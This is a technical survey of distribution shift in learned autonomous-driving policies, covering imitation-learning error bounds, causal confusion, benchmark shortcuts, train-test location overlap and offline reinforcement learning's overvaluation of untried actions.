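# Distribution shift in learned driving policies, and planning with learned prediction models

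## Learned driving policies, prediction models and kinds of distribution shift

A driving policy is a function that maps what an automated car observes to its next action, or to a short trajectory covering the next few seconds. Programmers can write this function by hand or fit a neural network to recordings of people driving. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces the second approach from ALVINN, an early network that steered a vehicle, to current systems that borrow from language and video models. A learned policy tends to work in situations that resemble its recordings but can fail under distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those it meets in use.

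One proposed remedy is to train a network only to predict how the surrounding traffic will move, and have an explicit planner use those predictions to choose the car's trajectory. An alternative is to keep the learned policy but have it drive in simulation during training, so that its training data include the results of its own mistakes.

### One decision cycle

The literature calls the controlled car the ego vehicle. Suppose it comes up behind a delivery van stopped half in its lane while another car approaches from the opposite direction. Perception turns camera images and lidar returns (laser distance measurements) into a description of the scene, including the lane edges and the positions and speeds of the van and the oncoming car. A motion prediction model then gives possible future trajectories of the other road users, usually with probabilities. Here, the oncoming car might keep its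 speed or slow to leave a gap. Planning determines what the ego vehicle will do, such as wait behind the van. Control converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation framework in which a planner outputs a sequence of positions and headings. A real car may be physically unable to follow that sequence, so a controller tracks it as closely as it can, and a simple model of vehicle motion computes where the car ends up.

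The car drives only the first part of a trajectory several seconds long, then observes the new situation and plans again. Teng, Hu and colleagues (2023) describe this as planning over a receding horizon in *Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*. Simulators commonly run this loop ten times per simulated second.

### A policy that outputs the trajectory, and a planner that scores candidates

A learned policy can replace most of this chain. Some learned policies are end-to-end models, in which a single trained network maps sensor data to a driving trajectory. Others start from the output of a perception system. Neither kind has to produce an explicit forecast of the oncoming car, and whatever the network has learned about oncoming cars may stay implicit in its weights.

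The planner-based design keeps the forecast in the open. The planner takes a set of candidate trajectories for the ego vehicle, sets each against the predicted motion of the traffic, and applies a cost function, a rule that scores a candidate for collision risk, progress, comfort and traffic law. In symbols, with $\mathcal{C}$ for the candidates, $\hat{y}$ for the predicted traffic and $J$ for the cost, the planner picks

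$$\tau^{*}=\arg\min_{\tau\in\mathcal{C}} J(\tau,\hat{y}).$$

Teng and colleagues describe the trade-off engineers usually see between separate modules and a single network. With separate modules, an engineer investigating a bad manoeuvre can look for the module that went wrong, whereas the cause is much harder to trace in a network without intermediate outputs. However, they point out that training optimises the single network for the whole driving task, and that no human-designed interface limits what information reaches the decision. Xu and colleagues add that errors accumulate as they pass from module to module. Karnchanachari and colleagues note that tuning a hand-written cost function until the driving looks human takes a lot of engineering effort.

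Many real systems mix the two designs. Xu and colleagues describe UniAD, MP3 and DiffStack as "modular end-to-end" systems, which keep perception, prediction and planning as recognisable parts but train them together under a shared objective. PLUTO, a baseline in *CaRL* (2025), outputs several learned trajectories with learned scores, and its users can add a hand-built planner's scoring rule. In other systems, a classical planner proposes the candidates and a learned model judges them. So a comparison of "policy" with "planner" is often between two hybrids that differ in which component makes the final choice.

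### States, actions, policy and reward

Reinforcement learning provides the standard vocabulary for these topics. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from a Markov decision process. A state $s$ describes the situation at one moment, which in driving includes the ego vehicle, the other road users, the road and the signals. An action $a$ is what the ego vehicle does, and a transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state. The policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in a state, though in practice it receives only an observation of the state, since sensors miss things. Other drivers' reactions to the ego vehicle are part of $T$ because they affect the next state.

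A reward $r(s,a)$ puts a number on each step. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, used a typical one, which rewarded speed and distance covered towards the goal and subtracted points for collision damage and for overlap with the pavement or the opposite lane. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

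where $H$ is the number of steps and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. (By convention this $J$ is a total to maximise, while the planner's $J$ above is a cost to minimise.)

Behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning both learn a policy from a fixed recording, without trying any action in the world. Behaviour cloning is imitation by supervised learning. It needs only pairs of state and expert action, and it trains the policy to reproduce the expert's recorded action in each recorded situation. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the reward and the next state, and it looks for a policy that may do better than the recorded drivers.

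### What a driving log holds and what it lacks

Karnchanachari and colleagues built one of the largest public driving logs, and it is fairly typical of such datasets. It contains 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore by human drivers who were told to drive naturally and safely. Software then reconstructed the tracks of objects around the car from the sensor data, using later frames to correct earlier ones. It also inferred the state of traffic lights from the movement of vehicles. If vehicles are crossing a junction in the direction that a light controls, the software labels that light green. The team left out heavy rain and night driving because both would have reduced the quality of the tracks.

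Most of the driving in any such log is easy because, according to *NAVSIM* (2024), human drivers are mostly standing still or going straight at nearly constant speed. On a 120-hour version of the same log, a dummy driver that only held its speed and heading scored 79% on a measure of safety, progress and comfort, compared with 91% for the humans. When the researchers kept only the scenes that the dummy handled badly and the human handled well, the dummy's score fell to 22%.

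Careful drivers also rarely come close to a crash, so driving logs contain few near-crashes. They rarely wander out of their lane, so the logs have few examples of steering back from the edge of the road. A policy needs those examples to learn how to recover from its own small mistakes.

Driving logs don't contain the outcomes of actions that nobody took. If the recorded driver waited behind the van, the log shows what the oncoming car did while she waited, but not what it would have done if she had pulled out. Levine and colleagues call questions about such outcomes counterfactual queries and place them at the core of offline reinforcement learning, because a policy that improves on the recorded driver must at some point act differently from her. More hours of driving help only partly. A larger log will include other drivers pulling out around other vans, but presumably most of them did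 so when the gap was comfortable, so their cases provide little evidence about a tight one.

### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop test compares a model's output with a recording, and the output does not affect what happens next. The usual measure is displacement error, the average distance between the planned positions and the human driver's recorded positions. It penalises a safe trajectory for differing from the human's. It also does not measure drift. As Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, the model always starts from a position the expert reached, so the test never requires it to recover from its own earlier errors.

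In closed loop, the car or the simulator executes the model's output, which changes what the model observes next. A small steering error therefore affects its input half a second later.

A closed-loop simulation must also specify how other road users move. In log replay, they repeat their recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does, while in reactive simulation they respond to it. Reactive traffic commonly uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a classical car-following formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its desired speed and its time gap to the vehicle ahead. Vehicles that follow this model brake for obstacles, but they are a crude approximation of human drivers. *nuPlan-R* (2025) criticises benchmarks that rely on the model and uses learned agents instead. Karnchanachari and colleagues replay pedestrians and cyclists from the log even in their reactive mode, because they considered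 the behaviour of these road users too uncooperative to model.

### Three kinds of shift

Policy-induced shift, which much of the literature calls "covariate shift", occurs when the policy's own actions lead it into states the expert did not visit. Suppose a cloned policy steers slightly too far right on an ordinary street. The car is now nearer the kerb than the human driver ever was, so the camera view is a little unfamiliar and the next action is less reliable, which can push the car further off course. This can happen even when the street and weather are the same as in the training data. In the theoretical worst case given by Levine and colleagues, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the length of the drive.

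Novel-scene shift comes from the environment, when a policy meets places, weather, road layouts or behaviour absent from its training data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues designed their experiments to include it. They trained policies in one simulated town with 2.9 km of road and tested them in a second with 1.4 km, under weather that included two conditions not used in training, a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset. A policy that copied its expert perfectly in the first town would still face this shift in the second. Unlike policy-induced shift, novel-scene shift can also appear in an open-loop test if the recording comes from the new place.

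Response shift, as one may call it, arises when other drivers respond to an ego vehicle that behaves unlike the recorded human. Return to the van. In the log the human waits, and the oncoming car comes through without slowing. A planner that pulls out instead may make that driver brake, swerve or sound the horn, and a prediction model fitted to the log has seldom had such reactions to learn from. A line of probability shows where the trouble lies. Let $y$ be the oncoming car's motion and $\pi_\beta$ the policy of the recorded human drivers. A model that predicts traffic from the scene alone learns

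$$p(y\mid s)=\sum_a p(y\mid s,a)\,\pi_\beta(a\mid s),$$

an average over what humans in the ego vehicle's position tended to do. Put another policy in place of $\pi_\beta$ and the left-hand side changes, although every other driver would react to any given action just as before.

Log replay cannot measure this shift, because the replayed road users do not respond to the ego vehicle. It also produces artefacts, such as a replayed car driving into an ego vehicle that stopped where the human driver had not. *NuPlan* (2021) cites earlier work in which non-reactive traffic accounted for the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation.

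The three kinds of distribution shift overlap on real roads. They also affect planners that do not imitate human drivers, because their prediction models are also learned from data. The more a planner departs from human driving habits, the more it depends on predictions for situations that are rare in the driving log.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A forecast can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, such as when a model trained only on dry roads has to predict how traffic moves on snow, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains no matter how much data there is. For example, when two drivers reach a narrow gap at the same time, one of them may not yet have decided whether to yield.

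The probabilities that a motion prediction model assigns to its trajectories mostly describe aleatoric uncertainty. They may not reflect epistemic uncertainty, since a network can assign 95% to one outcome in a scene unlike anything in its training data. Xu and colleagues use epistemic uncertainty to help choose which recordings to add to the training data. They score each scenario by its danger, the model's epistemic uncertainty about it and its distance from the existing data. As the model learns, its uncertainty about a given scenario falls, and that scenario becomes less useful to collect.

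### Four test environments

CARLA is an open-source simulator of artist-built towns, with traffic, pedestrians, weather and rendered camera images, in which a policy can drive in closed loop. On its public leaderboard the driving score is the percentage of the route completed times an infraction penalty, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* give as

$$P=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j},$$

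where $n_j$ counts infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is their weight: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.4 for running a red light. A single pedestrian collision therefore halves the score.

nuPlan is the benchmark that Karnchanachari and colleagues built on their log. It starts from recorded situations and simulates the positions of road users without re-rendering camera images, with either log-replay or reactive traffic. Its closed-loop score multiplies pass-or-fail terms, such as no at-fault collision and staying on the drivable area, by a weighted average of progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort.

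NAVSIM uses real camera images, and for that it gives up feedback. The model receives one recorded moment and commits to a four-second trajectory, which the simulator executes while the other traffic replays its log. The PDM score is

$$\text{PDMS}=NC\cdot DAC\cdot\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,C}{12},$$

with terms for no at-fault collision, drivable-area compliance, ego progress, time to collision and comfort. *S2Planner* (2026) rightly warns against reading this as a measure of long closed-loop driving. The second version, by Cao and colleagues, comes closer to one. It adds synthetic camera views, rendered in advance from positions up to two metres to either side of where the human driver ended up, and gives most weight to the views nearest the end of the model's own plan. This tests recovery from policy-induced shift without a full simulation.

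In *Bench2Drive*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) defined 220 CARLA routes of about 150 metres, five for each of 44 situations such as a cut-in or a parked obstacle. They report a driving score and a success rate, the share of routes finished in time without an infraction. They kept the routes short because penalties that multiply over several kilometres make scores erratic. However, *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that the towns in the test also appear in the training data, so the benchmark is a weak test of novel-scene shift.

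## How imitation learning fails away from its data

A cloned policy's small errors can compound under policy-induced shift. It can also fail in states that its data cover well if it relies on a cue that correlates with the expert's action in the log without causing it.

### Compounding error

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much damage small errors can do. Let $\pi^{*}$ be the expert and $\hat\pi$ the cloned policy. A drive lasts $T$ steps ($T$ is a number here, not the transition function), each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ now stands for the expected total cost of a drive under $\pi$. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the probability that $\hat\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert's, averaged over the steps of drives that the expert controls. Then

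$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^{*})+\epsilon T^{2}.$$

An open-loop test measures something like $\epsilon$, while $J(\hat\pi)$ measures closed-loop performance, so the bound limits how badly a policy with a good open-loop result can perform in closed loop.

The proof is short if the expert always acts the same way in the same state. Imagine two cars that start in the same state and meet the same chance events, one under the expert's control and one under the policy's. They stay in the same state until the policy first chooses a different action. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability of a different action at step $t$ in the states the expert reaches. The first disagreement falls on step $t$ with probability at most $\epsilon_t$, because until then the policy has been in the expert's states. After that the proof assumes nothing about the policy's behaviour. But no step can cost more than 1, so the remaining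 steps add at most $T-t+1$ to the total. Summing over every step at which the first disagreement could fall gives

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^{*})\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t=\epsilon T^{2}.$$

One factor of $T$ counts the opportunities to go wrong, and the other counts the steps for which the car may then stay wrong.

Take a policy with an error chance of 0.001 at each step and a drive of 600 steps, which is one minute at ten decisions per second. It gets through the minute without an error with probability $0.999^{600}$, about 55%. Suppose first that the car never recovers, so that the step of the first error and every later step cost 1. The expected cost is

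$$\sum_{t=1}^{600}\left(1-0.999^{t}\right)\approx 149,$$

or about a quarter of the minute. If instead the car recovers at once, each error costs a single step and the expected cost is $600\times 0.001=0.6$. The error rate on the expert's states is the same in both cases, so an open-loop test could not tell the two cars apart.

| Length of drive | Recovers at once | Never recovers | Bound $\epsilon T^{2}$ |
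|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 0.06 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 1 minute | 0.6 | 149 | 360 |
| 2 minutes | 1.2 | 502 | 1,440 |

If the car never recovers from an error, a one-minute drive accumulates 83 times as much loss as a six-second drive. The drive is ten times as long, so this growth is close to quadratic. Beyond a minute, the growth slows because most drives already contain an error and the loss at each step cannot exceed 1.

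Real errors mostly lie between these extremes. A car that needs two seconds to get back to the middle of its lane spends 20 steps away from it per error, or about 12 steps on average over the minute. The recoverability parameter measures this as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. It is small for a drift of 20 centimetres and large for pulling out in front of a lorry. Where it is small, training on states that the policy itself reaches can remove the quadratic growth. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) proposed this kind of training with the DAgger algorithm.

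### When the growth is only linear

The proof above takes $\epsilon$ as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) also analysed the training that produces it. They found that under certain conditions the excess cost of plain behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to $T$, with no extra help from the expert.

Their analysis counts disagreements per drive instead of per step. The earlier policy that makes an error in about 45% of one-minute drives has a $0.55^{20}$ chance, roughly six in a million, of matching 20 recorded drives at every step. If the candidates include the expert's own policy, at least one matches all 20 drives, and training will prefer it to any that don't. A candidate that still fits after $n$ drives will probably disagree with the expert in only about one drive in $n$, however long the drives are. A mistake has more time to do harm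 in a longer drive, but a faulty candidate is also more likely to disagree with the expert somewhere in a longer recording, which lets training rule it out.

In cost terms, their result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^{*})\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $R$ is the largest total cost a drive can have. If every step can cost up to 1, then $R=T$ and the growth is linear. The older analysis has a further factor of $T$. The result applies to training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to each recorded action. This loss is already common in practice.

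The quadratic growth returns if any of several conditions fails. First, the same policy must be used at every step. If training fits a separate policy for each step, there are more candidates to choose among, and data from early steps doesn't help reduce errors at late ones. Second, the expert must be deterministic. If the expert sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a single disagreement no longer rules a candidate out, and in the worst case the number of drives needed grows with $T^{2}$. Third, the expert must be among the candidates. If the best candidate still errs at a rate $\epsilon_{\text{apx}}$, the standard method's guarantee contains a term proportional to $RT\epsilon_{\text{apx}}$, which Foster and colleagues describe as tight in general.

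Human driving probably breaks the last two conditions. The same person brakes at different points on different days, and may react to something the car's cameras did not capture. The paper's experiments avoid the issue by design. The researchers trained neural networks as the experts and gave each imitator the same architecture as its expert, so the imitator could represent the expert's policy. In Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure must walk, and in the Atari game Beam Rider, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task once the researchers put the rewards on a common scale. It did grow in a language task that required closing brackets in the right order, where a longer sequence also needs a more complex expert.

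### When continuous actions make it worse

Counting exact agreement makes sense when a policy chooses among a few actions, but steering is continuous. If the human steers by 2.00 degrees and the policy by 2.01, that counts as a disagreement. A cloned policy will disagree at nearly every step, so the disagreement rate $\epsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound of $\epsilon T^{2}$ is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a curve of limited slope. From $n$ exact samples, a learner can come within about $1/n$ of the curve but, in the worst case, match it exactly almost nowhere.

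The natural repair is to measure the size of each action error. Let $L$ be the most that the future cost can change per unit of change in one action, with the cloned policy driving from then on. The excess cost is then at most

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^{*})\le L\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^{*}(s_t)\rVert,$$

where the states $s_t$ are the expert's. If the cloned policy damps disturbances, $L$ stays moderate however long the drive is. If it amplifies them, $L$ can grow exponentially with the length of the drive. Which of these happens depends on how the policy and the vehicle interact away from the expert's path, and a log of good driving has little information about that.

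Simchowitz and colleagues show that this can go wrong even in conditions that look favourable. In their main construction, the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a push dies away exponentially both with the expert in control and with no control at all. For any method that returns a smooth policy, either deterministic or with the same random noise added in every state, some problem in their family has an error during execution at least proportional to $1.05^{T}$ times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a fixed ceiling. Over 100 steps that factor is about 130. The 1.05 is specific to the construction and is not an estimate for cars.

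The construction uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections steady its own system but would make the other swing more and more widely, and there are too few recordings to tell which system the learner has. Both systems settle if left alone, but a policy that does nothing is a poor imitation. Any smooth policy that imitates well must therefore destabilise one of the two. The argument depends only on the trained policy, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning, which has the further problem of overvaluing untried actions.

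A policy can get around the result by outputting a block of several actions and carrying them out before its next observation, or by being a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise and can vary its randomness from state to state. In a simulation of the hard case, ordinary cloning built up large errors. A diffusion policy did better, and one that executed blocks of four or eight actions did better still. Sending no control beat every learned policy in the end, though this reflects how unfavourable the example is more than how robots behave in general. If the expert's recordings spread widely enough around the usual path, and the expert's corrections stabilise the system, then errors compound only to a limited extent even with ordinary cloning. But for systems that are unstable without control, some problems provably defeat every method that learns from the expert's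 trajectories alone.

The three analyses answer different questions, so their conclusions are compatible:

| | Ross and Bagnell | Foster and colleagues | Simchowitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of error | Different action, per step | Different action anywhere in a drive | Size of the action error |
| Main assumptions | A known error rate on the expert's states | Expert among the candidates and deterministic, one policy for all steps, logarithmic loss | Smooth expert, stable but unknown system, smooth learned policy |
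| Excess cost over $T$ steps | At most $\epsilon T^{2}$ | At most proportional to $T$ | In the worst case, grows like $1.05^{T}$ up to a ceiling |

A car doesn't fit neatly into any of the columns. Its actions are continuous, which counts against applying the linear result, and it isn't stable in the strong sense of the third column. On a straight road, a heading error of one degree moves the car about 17 centimetres sideways for every ten metres travelled, and only steering brings it back, so a cloned policy's recovery depends on its own corrections. The exponential result, however, concerns the worst case. Walker2d also has continuous actions and a deterministic expert, so the linear guarantee doesn't strictly cover it, yet its imitators' error did not grow with task length. The theory therefore leaves open a wide range of outcomes for driving, which only closed-loop experiments can narrow.

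### Cues that stop working when the policy drives

A policy that has learned the wrong reason for an action can fail even in the expert's states, whereas compounding error begins when the car leaves them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) identified this problem, which it also calls causal misidentification. The standard illustration is a camera view that includes a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so a policy can score well by braking when the light is on and ignoring pedestrians. When that policy drives, it doesn't start braking, because the light comes on only after it has braked.

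*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual symptom as low open-loop error but poor closed-loop driving. Recording more of the same driving doesn't remove a cue like the brake light, since the light will still come on with the brake in the new recordings. Extra information can even make the policy worse if it contains a more convenient cue.

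Even without a dashboard light that reveals the driver's previous action, a network can infer that action from how the view changes across past frames. People rarely change what they are doing from one tenth of a second to the next, so the previous action predicts the current one very well. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for policies that learn to repeat their previous action and miss the moments when it has to change. These moments are rare, so they contribute little to the training error.

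Researchers have tried to remove the misleading cues. De Haan and colleagues separate the observation into distinct factors, train a policy that can work with any subset of them, and then find the right subset by trying policies in the environment. They validated this method only in simplified settings where they had added the misleading cue themselves. The copycat paper assumes that the misleading cue is the previous action, so its method needs no trials in the environment during training. Pfrommer and colleagues work out which factors the policy can safely ignore by choosing the system's starting state. They tested the idea on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a robot arm, which are both much simpler than city driving.

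### The stopped car that stays stopped

A clear driving example is the inertia problem, which Codevilla, López and colleagues measured in the CARLA simulator in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light. At ten decisions per second, the log contains 300 steps with the car at rest, and at 299 of them the right action is to stay at rest. A policy that learns "if the speed is zero, do not accelerate" is wrong at only one of these steps (0.3%), but it never leaves the light. Removing the speed from the input does not solve the problem, because the network worked from a single image and could not learn without the speed when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed.

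Codevilla and colleagues recorded more than 400 hours of simulated driving in one town and kept 100 hours after filtering. The expert was a program with full knowledge of the scene. It drove at 35 km/h on straights and about 15 km/h in turns, slowed for pedestrians and cars ahead, and never changed lane or overtook. The imitator received one camera image, its own speed and a navigation command such as "turn left at the next junction". To test it, the researchers made the NoCrash benchmark, which has 25 routes at each of three traffic levels. An episode counts as a success if the car reaches its goal in time without a significant collision. Running a red light does not end the episode, so the success rates somewhat overstate how well the policy drives.

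To weaken the shortcut, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This encourages it to learn visual signs of how fast the car should be moving, such as a clear road ahead or the state of a traffic light. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over three runs, for models trained on ten hours of driving.

| Traffic | Training conditions, without speed prediction | Training conditions, with it | New town and weather, without it | New town and weather, with it |
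|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

Speed prediction helped in every row, though in regular traffic in the new town the gain was within the run-to-run variation. The cars still sometimes failed to restart. Dense traffic reduced scores more than the new town and weather did. With speed prediction, scores on empty roads fell by seven points in the new town and weather, but they fell by 55 points from empty roads to dense traffic even in the training town.

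Unexpectedly, the share of inertia failures rose as the training set grew from 2 to 100 hours. The team counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car had stood still with no throttle applied for at least eight seconds before time ran out. In most conditions, policies trained on ten hours of data did best, particularly in dense traffic and in places and weather new to the policy. The team argues that the extra hours mostly added more of the same uneventful driving, so common patterns came to dominate training.

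These networks were small by current standards, and their training data came from one artificial town, so the turning point at ten hours has little bearing on present systems. The result of any single training run is also unreliable. With the data fixed, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples could change the success rate by up to 42% in dense traffic. One network tended to brake too rarely and run into the car ahead, while another trained with the same data and settings kept stopping for no reason.

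### High scores without a view of the traffic

Later benchmarks offer similar shortcuts. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, tested how much of a high NAVSIM score depends on seeing the current traffic. They modified DrivoR, a camera-based end-to-end model, by removing its view of the current scene. The modified model instead receives encoded images from up to ten earlier drives that passed within 20 metres, along with the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command at the start of the test. The old images can show where the road goes and whether there is a crossing, but not which vehicles or pedestrians are there now.

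The model with memories scored 91.1 on the first version of NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 for DrivoR with its cameras. DrivoR scored 72.9 with neither cameras nor memories. Some of the memory model's success came from driving more slowly where traffic is usually dense, and much of the rest came from the starting speed and acceleration. In most scenes where the model stopped at a crossing or a red light, the recorded car was already braking when the test began, so the model only had to keep braking for the four seconds that NAVSIM scores. This is the copycat shortcut again, and it scores well here because the starting speed and acceleration come from a human driver who had seen the red light.

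In closed loop, the human's cue disappears after the first planning step because the model's own decisions then determine the car's speed. Löwens and colleagues ran the same models on 14 NAVSIM scenes in RealEngine, a simulator with realistic camera images. The memory model's score fell from 87.1 in open loop to 72.3 in closed loop, while DrivoR with cameras rose from 86.6 to 88.2. When the simulator inserted extra road users, the memory model scored 28.1, compared with 53.8 for DrivoR with cameras. On Bench2Drive, where every route starts with the car at rest, their driving scores were 34.7 and 61.0, respectively.

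These results show that a high score on NAVSIM is weak evidence that a model responds to traffic, though they don't prove that an ordinary camera model ignores it. Making the test longer doesn't solve this problem by itself. On HUGSIM, another closed-loop simulator, the memory model came close to the camera model (32.2 against 36.4) in episodes of up to 56 seconds, probably because the routes were mostly straight and required little interaction.

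### Overlap between training and test locations

The memory model explicitly stores earlier drives, but an ordinary network could hold similar information in its weights if it trained on the test streets. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of the test scenes in the first version of NAVSIM lie within four metres of a training scene. The test drives are separate recordings, but they follow the same streets, so a score on them could hide a weakness to novel-scene shift.

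To measure the effect, Poh and colleagues divided the data again, this time by area, so that only 0.2% of test scenes had a training scene nearby. All four cities still appear in the training, validation and test sets. They trained each model once on the original division and once on the new one, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set. Only the original training set often included the same locations from other drives.

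They tested DiffusionDrive, which uses cameras and lidar, and two camera-only models, Latent TransFuser (LTF) and DrivoR. As a control, they included Ego-MLP, a small network that receives the car's motion and past path but no view of the road, so it cannot recognise a place. Scores are on NAVSIM's 0-to-100 scale.

| Model | Original training data | Geographically separate data | Loss | Loss where an original training drive passed | Loss elsewhere |
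|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The models with sensors lost 3.4 to 6.1 points. The control lost 1.5, which roughly indicates how much the two training sets differ for reasons other than familiarity. The last two columns are stronger evidence. In them, a location counts as familiar if an original training drive passed within five metres in the same direction. At unfamiliar locations, the original training data gave no clear advantage. LTF's negative figure comes from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore and almost disappears without them. Training on another drive through a place helped DiffusionDrive almost as much as training on the test scene itself.

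The average score fell mainly because a small number of scenes failed completely. The share of scenes scoring zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR, while the remaining scenes lost little. The main cause was the car leaving the road. In some scenes it did so by only decimetres, but any exit scores zero, so the drop in score somewhat overstates how much worse the driving became.

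Two of the models, DiffusionDrive and LTF, also draw a map of their surroundings, and the maps show directly what they had memorised. With the original training data, DiffusionDrive predicted road outside its cameras' view almost as accurately as road within it (overlaps with the true map of 0.65 and 0.66), and LTF did nearly as well. Both models use input from a single moment, so they could not have seen the hidden road earlier in the drive. With geographically separate data, their accuracy fell, especially for the hidden road. Removing the map-drawing task from training did not close the gap in driving scores, which suggests that the models memorise places even when they are not trained to draw maps.

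The effect also appears on nuScenes, an older driving dataset from Boston and Singapore. When the training and test data came from separate geographic areas, the map accuracy of a model called SparseDrive fell by 59%, and the collision rate of its plans rose from 0.08% to 0.79%.

Löwens and colleagues, by contrast, had judged it unlikely that memorised locations were the main reason for DrivoR's performance. When they removed Pittsburgh from its training data, its score on Pittsburgh scenes from the second version of NAVSIM rose from 39.0 to 42.7. When they did the same with two towns in Bench2Drive, the driving score hardly changed (61.0 and 61.2) and the success rate rose from 24.1% to 27.7%.

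Poh and colleagues attribute the difference to the test. The second version of NAVSIM has a stage with synthetic camera views, but they used only recorded views, where remembering the place may help more. They repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with DiffusionDrive and LTF on recorded scenes from the first version. Both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point elsewhere, while Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. On the recorded stage of the second version, DiffusionDrive and LTF lost about 19 and 16 points in Pittsburgh.

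That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Löwens and colleagues' score includes both the recorded and synthetic stages, so a large loss on recorded scenes should have lowered it. Poh and colleagues did not run DrivoR in their Pittsburgh experiment, nor did they run the synthetic stage. DrivoR may depend less on memorized places than the other two models, though in their main experiment it lost 9.1 points at familiar Pittsburgh locations. That figure comes from one training run per division, while DiffusionDrive and LTF had three each. The Bench2Drive result is also hard to interpret, because a model that completes only a quarter of its routes has little room to get worse, and the change in success rate amounts to about two routes.

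There is strong evidence that familiar streets raise scores on recorded scenes, because the drop in score appears in all three models that use sensors and is concentrated where a training drive had passed. The models ranked in the same order on the new split, but the gaps between them changed. DiffusionDrive's lead over LTF shrank from 6.4 to 4.2 points, and DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 to 8.3. A difference of two or three points between models on the original benchmark may therefore reflect how well each one has memorized the streets.

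## How offline reinforcement learning overvalues untried actions

Behaviour cloning treats every recorded action as correct. If one driver in the log slows early for the stopped van and another brakes late and hard, the cloned policy learns from both. Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) point out in *Beyond Policy Support* that a planner trained this way can inherit the drivers' biases and poor decisions. A reward can rank the two drivers, for example by penalising harsh braking. Offline reinforcement learning can also combine the good parts of different drives, but this requires estimating how good each action is, including actions that nobody in the log took.

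### A maximum over guesses

Many of these methods learn a Q-function. $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best action at every later step. Q-learning takes each recorded transition, made up of a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}\bar Q(s',a'),$$

where $\bar Q$ is a slightly older copy of the network. Each update carries value back by one step, so a reward at the end of a manoeuvre gradually raises the values of the actions that led to it.

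The log supplies $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$, but the maximum is taken over every action available in $s'$, including those that no driver took there. The network estimates the values of those actions by extrapolating from other situations. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the maximum tends to select an estimate that is too high, and the update then passes the error back to the values of earlier actions.

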